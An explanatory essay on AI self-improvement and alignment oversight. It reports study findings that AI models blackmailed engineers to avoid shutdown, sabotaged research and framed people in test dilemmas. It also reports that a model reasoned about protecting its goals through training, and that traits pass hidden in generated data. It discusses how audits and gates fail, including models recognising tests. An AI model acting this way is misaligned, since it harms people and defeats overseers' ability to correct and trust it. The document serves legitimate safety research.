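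The difficulty extends beyond agents that prove theorems about arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Another approach is to drop the demand for certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on an observation by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't choose to modify that self when it had the chance. They prove that one kind of agent, which picks each action for its expected benefit, never strictly prefers to modify itself if two assumptions hold:

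- The world rewards the agent only for what it does. How it reaches its decisions makes no difference.
- A plan that is at least as good overall also looks at least as good at every single decision.

Demski and colleagues admit that the agent trusts itself largely because of the second assumption, that its decisions fit together well. They call their results sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice.

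This theory doesn't prevent anyone from building a successor. Developers have trained better models for years without proving anything about the models' aims. Löb's theorem rules out one very strong guarantee, so developers have to rely on evidence.

### No automatic check gets every case right

A developer could use an automatic gate instead of demanding proof. The gate, which might be a test suite or a reviewing model, would accept or reject each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

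Suppose the present program outputs 0 on a task where 1 is the right answer. Someone proposes a new program that first runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a program that is no better than the present one or reject a real improvement. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it has to be right at least two thirds of the time on every program. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

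*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also concludes that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can always determine whether a change is an improvement.

Most of the mathematics behind this is old. Moser and colleagues describe their result about gates as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, from 1953. The result still leaves room for useful checks, because a safety gate needn't accept every improvement. If its axioms are sound, a gate that requires proof, like the Gödel machine's, accepts no bad changes but rejects infinitely many good ones. For safety, rejecting a good change is usually better than accepting a bad one, though it will hold back a company racing its rivals.

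A gate can also answer a limited question exactly, such as which of 100 candidates solves the most tasks within a minute each. The gate takes longer than a minute to run all its tests, so a candidate that tries to run the gate on itself runs out of time. But Moser and colleagues use a chain of updates to show that a different problem remains.

An agent that can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, has a measured score of 0 and a true score of 10. If each update makes it solve one task quickly but lose the ability to solve another, five updates raise the measured score to 5 and lower the true score to 5. Every update met the gate's standard, and nobody tried to cheat. Testing the agent occasionally with a much longer time limit would expose the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the gap can grow if the system proposing the changes adapts to the schedule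 of longer tests.

These theorems don't cover people, because a person isn't a program that always halts with an answer. Outside human judgement is therefore worth having, although people may still misjudge some changes.

### How well alignment training carries over

Developers try to give models good aims through alignment training, then have to check whether those aims hold in situations that the training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated a failure in which Claude 4 models, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas they acted on their own with software tools. The researchers concluded that the good behaviour had largely failed to carry over from conversations to this setting.

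They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | 1% |
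| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of examples, with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. It also gave the best result in a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the problem nearly solved.

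Claude wrote most of this training material, so AI systems already help to pass on aims to other models. Kutasov and colleagues used Sonnet 4 to write the advice because Opus 4, a larger model, was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. Selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers worked worse than a simple filter, apparently because that model was poor at identifying good conduct in these situations.

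In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This method depends on the model learning from text, so it might not help a system that learned mainly by acting.

Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, even though someone who inspected only the final stage of training would have found no difference between them.

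These experiments show that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that it usually does. Lindsey writes that alignment training often carries over poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI system that designs its successor's training would put the successor in situations no earlier training had covered.

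In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, which is also the danger with Everitt's agents. Such occasional behaviour is a reason to test for the problem, but it isn't evidence that models generally resist correction.

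### Traits that pass through generated data

A model can also pass on a trait without reasoning about its successor. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Then they trained a copy of the original model on the lists, which contained nothing about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

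The result was more worrying with a model that previous training had made misaligned. Numbers with unpleasant associations were removed from its lists, but another model trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes gave harmful answers.

This probably happened because both models started with the same weights. Changing a model's weights to make it favor owls in its answers also slightly changes its other outputs, including numbers. Training a copy of the original model to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

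Inspecting generated data isn't always enough, because the data can look harmless to any reader and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. The risk is greatest in loops that repeatedly train one model on its own output. A new model that starts from random weights should be less exposed to this effect, although it can still learn bad habits from ordinary text. If developers kept records of which model wrote the data, they would know where to look for inherited traits.

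### How a small flaw could compound

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. A simple model shows what this would take. Let f be the share of a system's important actions that are harmful, g the factor by which this share grows each generation, and c the share of flaws that an audit finds and removes before the system builds the next one. After n generations,

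harmful share = f × (g × (1 − c))^n

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful at first (f = 0.1 per cent) and that share grows by half each generation (g = 1.5).

| Share of flaws the audit removes | Harmful actions after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 5.8% |
| One fifth | 0.25% | 0.62% |
| One third | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.02% | 0.006% |

Without an audit, about one action in 17 is harmful after ten generations. An audit that removes a third of the flaws in each generation keeps the flaw rate constant, and one that removes more lowers it. In general, if flaws multiply by a factor of g each generation, the audit must remove more than 1 − 1/g of them to make them rarer. If flaws doubled each generation, it would need to remove more than half.

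In a company test on past incidents, Anthropic's automated code reviewer caught about a third of the bugs, which is roughly the break-even share. But these were ordinary software bugs, and a hidden flaw in a model's aims could be much harder to find.

The formula also assumes that the audit is equally good at finding every flaw. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of flaw, equally common at first, and the audit removes two thirds of one kind but never finds the other. It still removes a third of all flaws in the first generation, but the kind it can't find keeps growing. After ten generations, 2.9 per cent of actions are harmful. Meanwhile, the audit finds half as many flaws in each generation as in the one before, so its reports look better and better.

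A second audit helps only if it catches flaws that the first misses. Two independent audits that each catch a third of the flaws would together catch five ninths, and the harmful share would fall to about 0.002 per cent after ten generations. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, so the second auditor should preferably be a person or a different kind of model.

Nobody has measured g for real models, and it could be below 1. Developers give each model new alignment training, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude's alignment has improved substantially since Opus 4.5. But people chose the tests and judged the results during that period. For full recursive self-improvement, the relevant value of g is the one when AI systems do that work too.

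### Who checks AI alignment research

AI systems might speed up alignment research as much as other AI research. In Anthropic's study of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, AI agents did far better than two researchers on a problem with a clear score. But the most important questions in alignment have no such score. If an AI system proposes a new training method and misbehaviour in tests falls to 1 per cent, the new model may have better aims, or it may be better at recognising tests.

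People can tell these explanations apart only with evidence that the AI researcher couldn't influence. They can keep some tests secret, look at behaviour in real use and have another team repeat the work. They can also examine the network's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. Any of these checks can miss a problem, but a method that passes several different ones deserves more trust than one that passes the same test many times.

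The auditors need testing as well. A developer can plant known flaws in practice models and count how many the auditors find. If they find 20 out of 60, the best estimate of their detection rate is a third, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 23 to 46 per cent. With g at 1.5, flaws would spread by 16 per cent a generation at the low end of that range and shrink by 19 per cent at the high end. Estimating the rate to within five points either way would take about 340 planted flaws. The results would still be too optimistic if real flaws were harder to find than planted ones.

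Chen and colleagues identify measurement that is good enough for governance as the field's most neglected area. Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in their survey deal mainly with the theory, limits or safety of self-improvement. They also point out that even a reliable evaluator can't determine whether its own standard is still the right one.

People will have less time to check each study as AI produces more research. If the number of AI-written safety studies grows tenfold and the number of human reviewers stays the same, each study gets a tenth of the review time. Reviewers could use AI to check the routine parts and spend their own time on the tests, the assumptions and a random sample of the results. They could also hold back any new training method until they have checked it, but alignment research would then advance only as fast as they could review it.
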